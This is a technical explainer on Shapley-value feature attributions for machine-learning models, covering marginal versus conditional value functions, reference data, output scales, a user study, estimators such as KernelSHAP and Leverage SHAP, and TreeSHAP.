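Researchers began seriously debating which value function is right when some tried to make SHAP software follow SHAP's definition more closely. Aas, Jullum and Løland, for example, developed better estimates of the conditional average. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) replied that this was a mistake because the marginal average, which Lundberg and Lee had used as an approximation, was the right quantity.

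Their argument relies on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that someone has a high income, we also learn something about their probable age and education. If we type a high income into the model's input field, we learn nothing about the other fields. Janzing and colleagues treat the numbers entered into the model as the causes of its output, and keep them separate from the real-world properties that they record. Setting the inputs in $S$ to fixed values, which causal notation writes as $do(X_S = x_S)$, leaves the distribution of the other inputs as it was. The expected output is then

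$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

which is the marginal value function. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of whether education causes income in the world. It requires only that the model's inputs determine its output, which is true of any model.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version mainly because it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. The original dummy axiom doesn't rule this out, because $x_2$ in the example above is a dummy in the model but not in the game. They state a dummy axiom for the model itself, which marginal values satisfy and conditional values violate.

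They also show that a conditional attribution can move in the opposite direction to the prediction. Take $f = 100x + y$ and three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x = 1$ raises the prediction from 100 to 101. But the conditional attribution of $y$ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9, because in these data $y = 0$ guarantees $x = 1$, which adds 100 to the prediction, whereas $x$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $y = 1$. The marginal attribution of $y$ rises from −0.67 to 0.33. Anyone who read the conditional attributions as effects would wrongly conclude that $y$ lowers the prediction.

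Janzing and colleagues also run simulations with linear models and count any departure from $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$ as an error. Marginal Shapley values have smaller errors, but on a linear model they equal that formula exactly, apart from sampling noise. The simulations therefore measure how far the two approaches diverge and can't establish which one is right.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application, and they give one example for each side.

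In the first, rejected applicants want to know what to change to get a loan. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This had to happen because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The experiment is still a fair illustration of a drawback of conditional values for applicants, who may put effort into changing a feature that the model doesn't use.

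The other case, from cancer research, combined real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. The model predicting the response was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want that, because they are using the regression only to find genes that affect the response.

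Chen, Janizek and colleagues also repeated the test with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated predictors. They found that marginal values then reflected the correlations better, because the model itself spread the credit. If we want to learn about the world, choosing a suitable model may work as well as changing the value function.

They also trained a linear model of five-year mortality on health-survey data from 25,535 people, using four features that did not include body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the list of features to be explained, it received substantial conditional attributions, and the attributions of the four real inputs shrank. So conditional attributions depend on which variables the analyst lists, including ones the model doesn't use.

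*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws a harsher conclusion, that these explanations fail to serve their purpose in general and should be limited to narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen, Covert and colleagues answer that any method has to decide how to divide credit among correlated features, as the old problem of unstable regression coefficients shows. This defends the Shapley value well against its competitors, but a reader who sees a bar chart labelled "SHAP" still can't tell which of the two questions it answers.

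Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the question is what a model does with its inputs. A conditional attribution reflects both the model and the data, and readers can't tell from the number alone how much of it comes from each.

### Inputs that never occur

Marginal values also have a weakness. Overwriting some features of a real row while keeping the others can produce a person who is two metres tall and weighs 40 kilograms, or a pregnant man. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's outputs on them may be unreliable, but they are still included in the average.

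Suppose two binary inputs are always equal, and each is 1 with probability 0.5. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ then make the same prediction for every input that can occur. Both predict 1 at (1, 1) and 0.5 on average. At that input, the marginal attributions are (0.5, 0) for $f$ and (5.5, −5) for $g$, while the conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for both.

The values 5.5 and −5 describe $g$ faithfully only if its behaviour on impossible inputs counts. If the inputs come from two sensors and one might fail, the large coefficients are the most important fact about the model, and the conditional values don't show it. If the inputs can never differ, the large coefficients always cancel, so users will never notice them.

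*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise between on- and off-manifold value functions. Its value function combines the model with the density $p$ of the data, so a coalition's value also depends on how plausible the filled-in input is. The attributions then add up to $f(x)\,p(x) - f(x')\,p(x')$ instead of the difference between the two predictions. A user who wants to know why a score is 0.9 and not 0.2 therefore loses completeness in its usual sense, which would make the attributions add up to 0.7.

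### Estimating the conditional average

A marginal average is easy to estimate without bias from a random sample of rows, but a conditional average is hard to estimate because few rows match the known values. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. The data may contain nobody else of exactly that height, in which case the average is just that person's own prediction.

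Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case, where every value in an input is unique in the data. Whichever feature is added first then identifies the row and gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and the later features get nothing. Each feature is added first equally often, so all the attributions are equal, whatever the model does. They tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients with a linear model that used only three of the ten features. With exact matching, the seven unused features got non-zero attributions. After they added a tiny amount of noise, which made every value unique, all ten features got identical attributions.

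One remedy is to accept near matches, such as heights within 0.025 feet. Someone has to choose the width, and in the diabetes data different widths led to different attributions. Near matches also become scarce as the number of known features grows.

The alternative is to fit another model. If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the conditional averages have a closed formula, which is how 0.8 arose in the example above. On data with another shape, the formula can be badly wrong. More flexible approaches train a generative model to produce plausible values for the gaps, or train a surrogate model $g$ to reproduce the original predictions from incomplete inputs by minimising

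$$E\bigl[\,(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\,\bigr]$$

over random coalitions $S$. The minimum occurs where $g(x_S)$ equals the conditional average of $f$. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider these two approaches the most promising, but they point out that the true conditional averages are unknown except in very simple cases such as simulated data, so it is difficult to tell how large the errors are. An analyst who chooses conditional values therefore has to trust a second model in order to explain the first.

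Researchers are still working on this problem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tabular data to estimate the conditional distributions. It describes the conditional formulation as standard, whereas Chen, Covert and colleagues list both the marginal and conditional versions as common and find the marginal one much simpler to estimate. Methods for tree models have their own shortcuts for both.

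### Using causal knowledge

If we know how the features influence one another in the world, we can compute causal Shapley values. These use the model's expected output after an intervention on a feature in the world, not just on the model's input. In the example with correlation 0.8, $x_2$ might be years of education and $x_1$ income, with education partly causing income. Raising someone's education to 1 would raise their income to 0.8 on average, so $x_2$ again gets 0.4. If $x_1$ caused $x_2$ instead, or if both had a common cause, intervening on $x_2$ would not change $x_1$, and the attributions would be (1, 0).

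*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) also uses causal knowledge, but to restrict the orders in which features arrive. It counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so education enters first and gets 0.8, and income gets the remaining 0.2. Even with an agreed causal story, income and education can get either 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.8, depending on whether education should share credit with income for the effect it has through income.

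Both are reasonable answers for someone studying how a disadvantage in education leads to rejected loan applications. But they require a causal graph, and Chen, Covert and colleagues note that nobody has one in the vast majority of cases.

### Compared to whom?

The reference data need as much thought as the value function. For example, if a risk score is $0.5 \times (\text{age} - 40)$, plus 10 for smokers, a 70-year-old smoker scores 25.

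| Reference group | Average score | Age | Smoking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone (mean age 40, 20% smokers) | 2 | +15 | +8 |
| People aged 70 (10% smokers) | 16 | 0 | +9 |

Age is the main reason for the patient's high score when the patient is compared with everyone, but it explains nothing when the comparison is with other 70-year-olds. Both rows are correct. A life insurer setting prices might want the first comparison, and a doctor advising the patient would get more use from the second.

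Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the reference to fit the reader. A rejected applicant can't become younger, so a reference with the same age gives age an attribution of zero and divides the difference in predictions among features the applicant can change. But this reference would also hide age discrimination, so an auditor should not accept it.

A row of zeros is a common but often poor default. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model in which being male lowers the prediction by 10. With a zero reference, a man's gender gets an attribution of −10 if the data encode male as 1, but zero if they encode male as 0, although the models are equivalent and the man is the same. Using the average of each feature as the reference removes this problem but describes somebody who is half male and half female. In images, black pixels always get zero attribution with a black reference,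 even if the model relies on a dark shape.

These difficulties are reasons to use a set of real rows rather than a single reference. A random sample works well if it is large. When only a few rows can be used, Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend clustering the data first so that those rows cover it better.

### Probability or log-odds

A classifier's output can be expressed as a probability $p$ or as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of ½, and equal steps in log-odds change the probability less as it approaches 0 or 1. For classification, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines the model's output as the score before it is converted into a probability, but people who receive a decision usually think in probabilities.

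Suppose a model of loan default starts at log-odds of −4 and adds 2 for a recent job loss and 4 for missed payments. The reference applicant has neither, and the applicant whose prediction we want to explain has both.

| Known features | Log-odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| Job loss | −2 | 0.119 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.500 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 |

In log-odds, job loss gets an attribution of 2 and missed payments get 4, whichever is added first. In probabilities, job loss raises the prediction by 0.101 if it is added first and by 0.381 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 0.241. Missed payments get 0.622, which is about 2.6 times the attribution for job loss, compared with twice in log-odds. The features also interact in probabilities, although the model only adds them in log-odds.

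An attribution's sign can also differ between log-odds and probability. Suppose a model has one feature and ten reference applicants, nine with log-odds of 0 and one with log-odds of 10. The average log-odds are 1, and the average probability is 0.55. For an applicant with log-odds of 0.5, and so a probability of 0.62, the feature's attribution is −0.5 in log-odds and +0.07 in probability. The signs differ because the one extreme applicant raises the average log-odds from 0 to 1 but the average probability only from 0.50 to 0.55. Log-odds are better for studying the structure of a logistic model, and probabilities are better for telling someone why their estimated risk is 62%. Attributions on one scale can't be converted to the other afterwards, so the scale has to be chosen before computing them.

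### Do readers benefit from the choice?

Most of the dispute has relied on examples and axioms. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (April 2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested what happens when people use the attributions. Their audit compared eight value functions on five data sets about maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. They explained a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees on each data set. They trained the same type of neural network to produce the attributions for every value function, so that differences between algorithms wouldn't affect the comparison.

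The 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They didn't know which value function had produced the attributions. For each case they chose "risk" or "no risk", stated how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

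The table gives odds ratios. For correct decisions and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all the explanations.

| Missing features come from | Correct decision | Clarity | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A row of zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The mean of each feature | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform draws over each feature's range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
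| Real rows (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Separate draws for each feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Rows similar to the input (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Altered inputs with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows with model outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the value functions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage reviewers to rely too much on the model. They describe the rise in confidence as consistent across explanations, which somewhat overstates their results. All eight ratios are above 1, but for half of them, including the one for the marginal value function, the increase is within the margin of error.

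The conditional result needs particular caution because the network that produced its attributions agreed with a slower, more exact calculation on the most important feature only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the marginal version. For the altered inputs the figure was 53%. So the two value functions with the least accurate attributions raised confidence most. This doesn't prove that the inaccuracy caused the confidence, but participants didn't become warier of attributions that often named the wrong top feature.

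The audit also found that common automatic metrics, including tests of faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. People tended to be less confident when an explanation concentrated the attribution on a few features, although designers often assume this makes explanations easier to read.

Only five of the participants were professionals, so the results may not carry over to experienced fraud teams. Participants were also asked to judge the case, not the model, so a value function could describe the model very well without improving their decisions. On this evidence, a bank can't justify marginal or conditional values by claiming that they improve its reviewers' decisions. It has to decide whether the reviewers need to know which inputs the model uses or what the inputs indicate about its prediction, and label the chart accordingly.

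## Estimating Shapley values for any model

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalitions, because each feature is either known or missing. For a black-box model, an exact calculation has to evaluate them all, because the worth of one coalition does not determine the worth of another. Twenty features form 1,048,576 coalitions. If the marginal value function averages over 100 reference rows, explaining one prediction takes about 105 million model calls, and with 30 features it takes about 107 billion. Some methods avoid this by using the internal structure of a tree or a neural network. The estimators in this section work for any model because they use only its outputs, and they reduce the number of calls by evaluating a sample of coalitions.

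### Sampling orders of arrival

A Shapley value is an average over all orders in which features can arrive, and we can estimate an average from a random sample. To estimate the attribution of feature $i$ for an input $x$, Štrumbelj and Kononenko repeat these steps $m$ times:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Draw a random reference input $y$.
3. Build an input that takes feature $i$, and every feature before it in the order, from $x$ and the rest from $y$.
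4. Build a copy of that input in which feature $i$ also comes from $y$.
5. Run the model on both and record how much higher the output is with $x_i$ than with $y_i$.

The estimate is the average of the $m$ recorded differences.

Suppose an applicant earns \$30,000, is 50 years old and owes \$8,000, and the reference applicant earns \$60,000, is 35 and owes \$2,000. To estimate the attribution of income, we draw the order debt, income, age. Both inputs then have the applicant's debt of \$8,000 and the reference age of 35, and differ only in income. If the model gives a default probability of 0.30 with the applicant's income and 0.18 with the reference income, the recorded difference is 0.12.

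The Shapley value is an average over orders, and the worth of each coalition is itself an average over many reference inputs. The algorithm samples an order and a reference together in each draw, so it never calculates the worth of a coalition. The expected difference is exactly $\varphi_i$, so the estimate is unbiased. Drawing the references from real rows, instead of uniformly as in the 2010 paper, gives the marginal value function.

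### How many draws are enough

If a single difference has variance $\sigma_i^2$, the average of $m$ of them has variance $\sigma_i^2/m$ and is approximately normally distributed around the true attribution. To keep the error below $e$ with 99% confidence, we need

$$m = \frac{z^2\,\sigma_i^2}{e^2}, \qquad z \approx 2.58$$

When the model outputs a probability, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. For an error below 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 draws, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko round to 65,000. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula because the precision of a sample average depends on how much the sampled values vary and how many we draw, and hardly at all on the size of the population.

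The total number of model calls grows with the number of features, because we repeat the procedure for each one and every draw takes two calls. In the worst case, 20 features need 2.6 million calls, more than the million or so that an exact calculation takes with a single reference input. For 30 features, the procedure needs 3.9 million calls in the worst case, compared with more than a billion for the exact calculation.

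Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured variances well below the worst case, using eight types of classifier on 23 data sets. The largest variance for any feature in a data set ranged from 0.03, on heart-arrhythmia data with 279 features, to 0.44, on an artificial data set. These variances correspond to about 2,000 and 29,000 draws. On the artificial data sets, where they could calculate exact values, about 1,000 draws per feature already gave reasonably small errors.

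Explaining a model that has learned little takes few draws because its output barely changes with the input. One naive Bayes classifier, no more accurate than always guessing the most common class, needed only a few. A neural network that had overfitted random data needed many more, although the patterns it had learned were not real.

Most explanations with an error below 0.01 took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop of the time. The exception was the arrhythmia data, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour.

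By 2014 they had improved the algorithm in two ways. Adaptive sampling first takes a few draws for every feature to estimate its variance, then gives each further draw to the feature where it will reduce the error most. Suppose one feature has a variance of 0.25 and another 0.01, and we have 600 draws to divide between them. An equal split gives a total squared error of 0.25/300 + 0.01/300 ≈ 0.00087. Giving 500 draws to the more variable feature and 100 to the other lowers it to 0.0006. The second improvement, quasi-random sampling, replaces random numbers with a sequence that covers the range more evenly. Adaptive sampling brought most of the gain.

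The algorithm still makes two model calls to get one feature's marginal contribution. We can instead follow an order from start to finish, replacing the reference values with the applicant's one at a time. This gives a marginal contribution for every feature in $n + 1$ calls, so a model with 20 features needs 21 calls instead of 40. Permutation SHAP, part of the SHAP software library, works this way.

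The three-feature model $f = x_1 x_2 + x_3$, explained at (1, 1, 1) with zeros as the reference, has exact attributions of ½, ½ and 1. In any one order, $x_1$ contributes 1 if it is added after $x_2$ and 0 if it is added before. The two cases are equally likely, so the variance of its contribution is ¼. After 100 random orders the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, and getting the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 16,600 orders. The contribution of $x_3$ is always 1, so one order is enough. If we also evaluate each order in reverse, $x_1$ contributes 0 in one direction and 1 in the other, so the average is exactly ½ after one order and its reverse.

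### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee turned the calculation into a regression, which they called KernelSHAP. The additive explanation predicts that a coalition $S$ is worth $\phi_0$ plus the attributions of its members. If features interact, no set of attributions can get every coalition right, so we look for the closest fit:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

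The weight $\pi(S)$ is the Shapley kernel. Its denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, which makes the weight infinite, so the fit must be exact for both. This forces $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and the attributions to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Programs impose these two conditions as constraints and leave the two terms with infinite weight out of the sum.

With four features the weights are:

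| Known features | Coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

To see why these weights produce Shapley values, set the derivatives of the constrained problem with respect to $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ to zero, and subtract one equation from the other. Everything that involves the other attributions cancels, which leaves

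$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

The Shapley formula gives the same difference, because each bracket appears in it once with the weight for coalitions of size $|T|$ and once with the weight for size $|T|+1$, and the two weights add up to the fraction above. For any two features, the difference between their regression coefficients therefore equals the difference between their Shapley values. The coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same total, so they are identical.

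The regression has a closed solution. Write each coalition as a vector $z$ of ones and zeros. Let $A$ be the weighted average of $zz^\top$ over the coalitions between the two ends, and $b$ the weighted average of $z\,[v(z) - v(\mathbf{0})]$. Then

$$\phi = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1} b - v(\mathbf{1}) + v(\mathbf{0})}{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

Here $A^{-1}b$ is the best fit if we ignore the required total, and the fraction adjusts the fit to match that total. For $f = x_1 x_2 + x_3$, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones all have the same weight. The fit without the constraint is (0.3, 0.3, 0.8), which adds up to 1.4 instead of 2. The correction adds 0.2 to each attribution and gives (½, ½, 1).

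Using every coalition saves no computation, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel and calculates $A$ and $b$ from the sample. Every coalition sampled helps to determine all $n$ attributions. Lundberg and Lee claimed that KernelSHAP therefore needs fewer evaluations than sampling orders, and later tests mostly support this. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) gave each method $40n$ evaluations on eight data sets. KernelSHAP's average squared error was 41% lower than Permutation SHAP's, although Permutation SHAP did better on two of the data sets.

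However, regression on a small sample of coalitions can return the wrong Shapley values even when they satisfy completeness exactly. This happens in the three-feature case if we draw only the coalitions with one known feature. They are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the total has to be 2, so the regression returns (⅓, ⅓, 4⁄3). It also happens if we draw only the coalitions with two known features, in which case the regression returns (⅔, ⅔, ⅔).

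### Pairing each coalition with its complement

To remedy this, Covert and Lee (2020) proposed in *Improving KernelSHAP* that whenever we draw a coalition, we also evaluate its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In the three-feature case, the coalition $\{1\}$ is worth 0, which alone would give $\phi_1 = 0$. Its complement $\{2,3\}$ is worth 1 out of a total of 2, which alone would give $\phi_1 = 1$. With both, the regression gives ½, the correct value. A second pair determines another attribution, and the total then determines the last one.

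This works because pairing lets an additive model represent an interaction between two features. Suppose a model's output rises by $c$ only when two features are both present. For each coalition, we average the gain from adding its features to the empty coalition and the drop from removing them from the full one. If the coalition contains both features, the gain and the drop are both $c$, so the average is $c$. If it contains only one, the gain is 0 and the drop is $c$, so the average is $c/2$. Each feature therefore contributes $c/2$, which is its Shapley value.

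*PolySHAP* (2026) extends KernelSHAP by adding product terms to the regression. It proves that KernelSHAP with pairing gives the same attributions as a paired regression that includes a term for every pair of features. Pairing thus gives the benefit of those extra terms without fitting them. Paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact for any model whose interactions involve at most two features, once the sample is large enough to determine the fit. Interactions among three or more features can still cause errors.

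Covert and Lee also examined whether KernelSHAP is biased. This is hard to prove either way, because KernelSHAP estimates both $A$ and $b$ from the same sample and then divides one by the other. But $A$ depends only on the sampling probabilities, which we know, so we can calculate it exactly and estimate only $b$. The resulting estimator is provably unbiased. The table shows how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy, as a multiple of the number the fastest version needed.

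| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast-cancer subtypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing made the original version about nine times faster on average. The unbiased version was far slower than the original on every data set. With an additive model, for example, the original recovers the attributions exactly as soon as the sampled coalitions determine the fit, because the random errors in $A$ and $b$ cancel. The unbiased version uses the exact $A$, so the errors in $b$ remain. Covert and Lee measured a negligible bias in the original and recommend using it. This is sensible because being unbiased on average does little to make a single run accurate.

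### Choosing coalitions by leverage

KernelSHAP takes its sampling probabilities from the regression weights, which is a heuristic choice. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced them with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single row can influence a regression. Calculating these normally requires the whole table of data, which here has $2^n - 2$ rows. Musco and Witter proved that for this regression the leverage score of a coalition is simply

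$$\ell_S = \binom{n}{|S|}^{-1}$$

so all coalition sizes have the same total score. We can draw a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size, and reweight the regression to allow for the new probabilities. The Shapley value also gives equal total weight to each size. With 100 features, KernelSHAP spends about 20% of its draws on coalitions that have just one feature known or just one missing, compared with 2% for Leverage SHAP, the new method.

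They tested it on tree models, whose exact attributions they could calculate. The table converts their mean squared errors at $10n$ evaluations into typical errors as a percentage of the overall size of the attributions. The library's version of KernelSHAP already uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

| Data set | Plain KernelSHAP | Library KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
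| California | 17.3% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Adult | 24.4% | 10.2% | 6.4% |
| NHANES | 23.3% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Communities | 34.4% | 15.2% | 11.8% |

Pairing seems to matter more than leverage scores on the harder data sets. In a separate test, Musco and Witter found that pairing reduced the squared error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

Leverage SHAP also comes with a guarantee. With a number of evaluations that grows like $n \log n$, its estimate $\tilde\phi$ satisfies, with high probability,

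$$\lVert \tilde\phi - \phi \rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2$$

A larger sample makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. $\gamma$ measures how badly an additive function fits the value function. It is zero for a model without interactions and grows as interactions become more important. In the experiments, errors grew as $\gamma$ did. Nobody knows $\gamma$ before explaining a new model, so analysts can use the guarantee to see how the required number of evaluations grows with the number of features, but not to decide how many to run.

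According to Musco and Witter, KernelSHAP itself had no guarantee of this kind until 2025, when Tyler Chen and colleagues proved one in a framework that covers both methods. *Adalina* (2026) shows that for value functions within a fixed range, a modified version of the unbiased KernelSHAP needs a number of evaluations proportional to $n$, with no logarithmic factor. These results concern growth rates and worst cases, so they don't contradict the measurements in which the original unbiased version was by far the slowest.

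### Correcting an approximate model

KernelSHAP works best when the value function is nearly additive. Witter and colleagues allow a more flexible approximation and then correct its errors. They evaluate a sample of coalitions, fit a function $h$ to the results, and use the additivity of the Shapley value:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \varphi_i(h) + \varphi_i(v - h)$$

If $h$ is a linear function or a set of decision trees, we can calculate its Shapley values quickly and exactly. We then need sampling only to estimate the Shapley values of the remaining error, $v - h$. If $h$ fits $v$ well, this error is small, and so is the sampling noise.

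The function $h$ can overfit the coalitions it was trained on, which makes the remaining errors look smaller than they are. To prevent this, Witter and colleagues split the sample into ten parts, fit $h$ to nine, and estimate the correction from the tenth. They repeat this for each part and average the results. This procedure, called cross-fitting, makes the estimate unbiased. Without it, the correction for a linear $h$ is zero and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP.

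With trees as the approximation and $40n$ evaluations, the average squared error was 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The improvement varied widely between data sets. Compared with Leverage SHAP, the error was about 280 times lower on NHANES but only about 11% lower on a synthetic data set with independent features, and Leverage SHAP was more accurate on the real-estate data. For the data sets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, which may favour a tree-based approximation. With few evaluations, the trees have too little data to learn from, and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

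Other researchers have begun to use the method. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), which measures how strongly different variables confound a causal estimate, uses it in its main experiments. The paper describes its estimators as consistent, meaning that they return the exact Shapley values after evaluating all the coalitions. *ShaplEIG* (2026), which applies Bayesian experimental design to the choice of coalitions, also treats consistency as a requirement. This requirement is weak, because anyone who has evaluated every coalition can calculate the exact values without an estimator.

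*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) extends the idea behind pairing by fitting only the odd part of the value function, which is half the difference between a coalition's worth and its complement's. The rest can't affect the result, because whatever it adds to a feature's contribution when features are added in one order, it subtracts in the reverse order. *ShapleyOG* (2026) also fits only the odd part, using adaptive sampling and Gaussian processes, which provide uncertainty estimates.

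### How many evaluations to buy

With a dozen features or fewer, it is usually best to calculate the Shapley values exactly. Twelve features form 4,096 coalitions, so 100 reference rows require about 410,000 model calls, which a fast model can handle easily.

For larger problems, the tests above suggest starting with $40n$ evaluations, at which the library's KernelSHAP had a typical error of about 3% of the overall size of the attributions. For 100 features, that is 4,000 coalitions, or 400,000 model calls with 100 reference rows. But the error can still be large relative to a minor feature's attribution. If the attributions have an overall size of 1 and the 3% error is spread evenly over 100 features, each attribution is off by about 0.003. The ranking of features with attributions of 0.002 and 0.004 is then little better than a guess, and some small attributions may have the wrong sign.

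It is better to measure the error in each case. For sampled orders, the standard error of an attribution is the standard deviation of the recorded differences divided by $\sqrt{m}$. For KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee suggest running it on several small batches, measuring the variance of the attributions between batches, and scaling that variance down to the full sample. Suppose an analyst evaluates 10,000 coalitions in 20 batches of 500, and the attribution for income has a standard deviation of 0.04 across the batches. The full-sample estimate then has a standard deviation of about $0.04/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.009$, so a 95% interval extends about 0.018 on either side of it. The batches are part of the full sample, so this requires no extra model calls.

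Their stopping rule divides the largest of these standard deviations by the gap between the highest and lowest attributions, and ends the run when the ratio falls below a chosen threshold, such as 1%. If the gap in this example is 0.5 and income has the largest standard deviation, the ratio is 1.8%. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so reaching 1% would take about 3.2 times as many, or 32,000 coalitions. Such forecasts tend to be too high early in a run and improve as it continues.

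The scaling assumes independent draws, but draws aren't independent in software that never draws the same coalition twice. For this case, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes two versions of the bootstrap, which estimates variability by resampling the data.

These error bars usually leave out the uncertainty from the choice of reference rows. If KernelSHAP uses the same 100 rows throughout, the intervals cover only the uncertainty in attributions computed against those rows, and a different 100 could shift every attribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm draws a new reference for each sample, so its standard errors also include the variation between references. A KernelSHAP user can get a similar result by drawing new reference rows for each batch.

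An analyst without error bars can rerun the explanation with a different random seed. If the top features change places or an attribution changes sign, the sample was too small. Another warning sign is a non-zero marginal attribution for a feature that the model ignores. For example, if a model computes $x_1 x_2$ and ignores $x_3$, the exact attributions at (1, 1, 1) with a zero reference are (½, ½, 0). Unpaired KernelSHAP gives $x_3$ an attribution of ⅓ if it draws only coalitions with one known feature, and −⅓ if it draws only those with two. An easy way to check KernelSHAP is therefore to add a column of random numbers that the model never reads. This check doesn't work for methods that sample feature orders, because they give an ignored feature exactly zero in every draw, even when the sample is too small.

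## Faster computation for trees, neural networks and language models

Sampling methods use only a model's outputs. If we also know how the model computes those outputs, we can often get attributions much faster, and for decision trees we can get them exactly. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is below \$40,000, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine hundreds of such trees. Because the Shapley value is additive, we can explain each tree separately and combine the attributions the same way the model combines the trees' predictions.

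An unpublished heuristic by Saabas follows the input down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that point. Suppose a tree outputs 10 if two binary inputs are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and all four input pairs are equally likely. If the tree tests $x_1$ first, the average prediction for the input (1, 1) rises from 2.5 to 5 and then to 10. The two features are interchangeable, but $x_1$ gets 2.5 and $x_2$ gets 5 because the heuristic considers only the order in which the tree tests them.

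Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, replaced it with TreeSHAP, which averages over all orders and gives each input 3.75.

### TreeSHAP step by step

TreeSHAP defines the value of a coalition by following the input down the tree. At a test on a known feature, we follow the branch that the input takes. At a test on a missing feature, we follow both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by the number of training rows that went down it. Doing this separately for every coalition would take exponential time, so TreeSHAP goes through the leaves instead.

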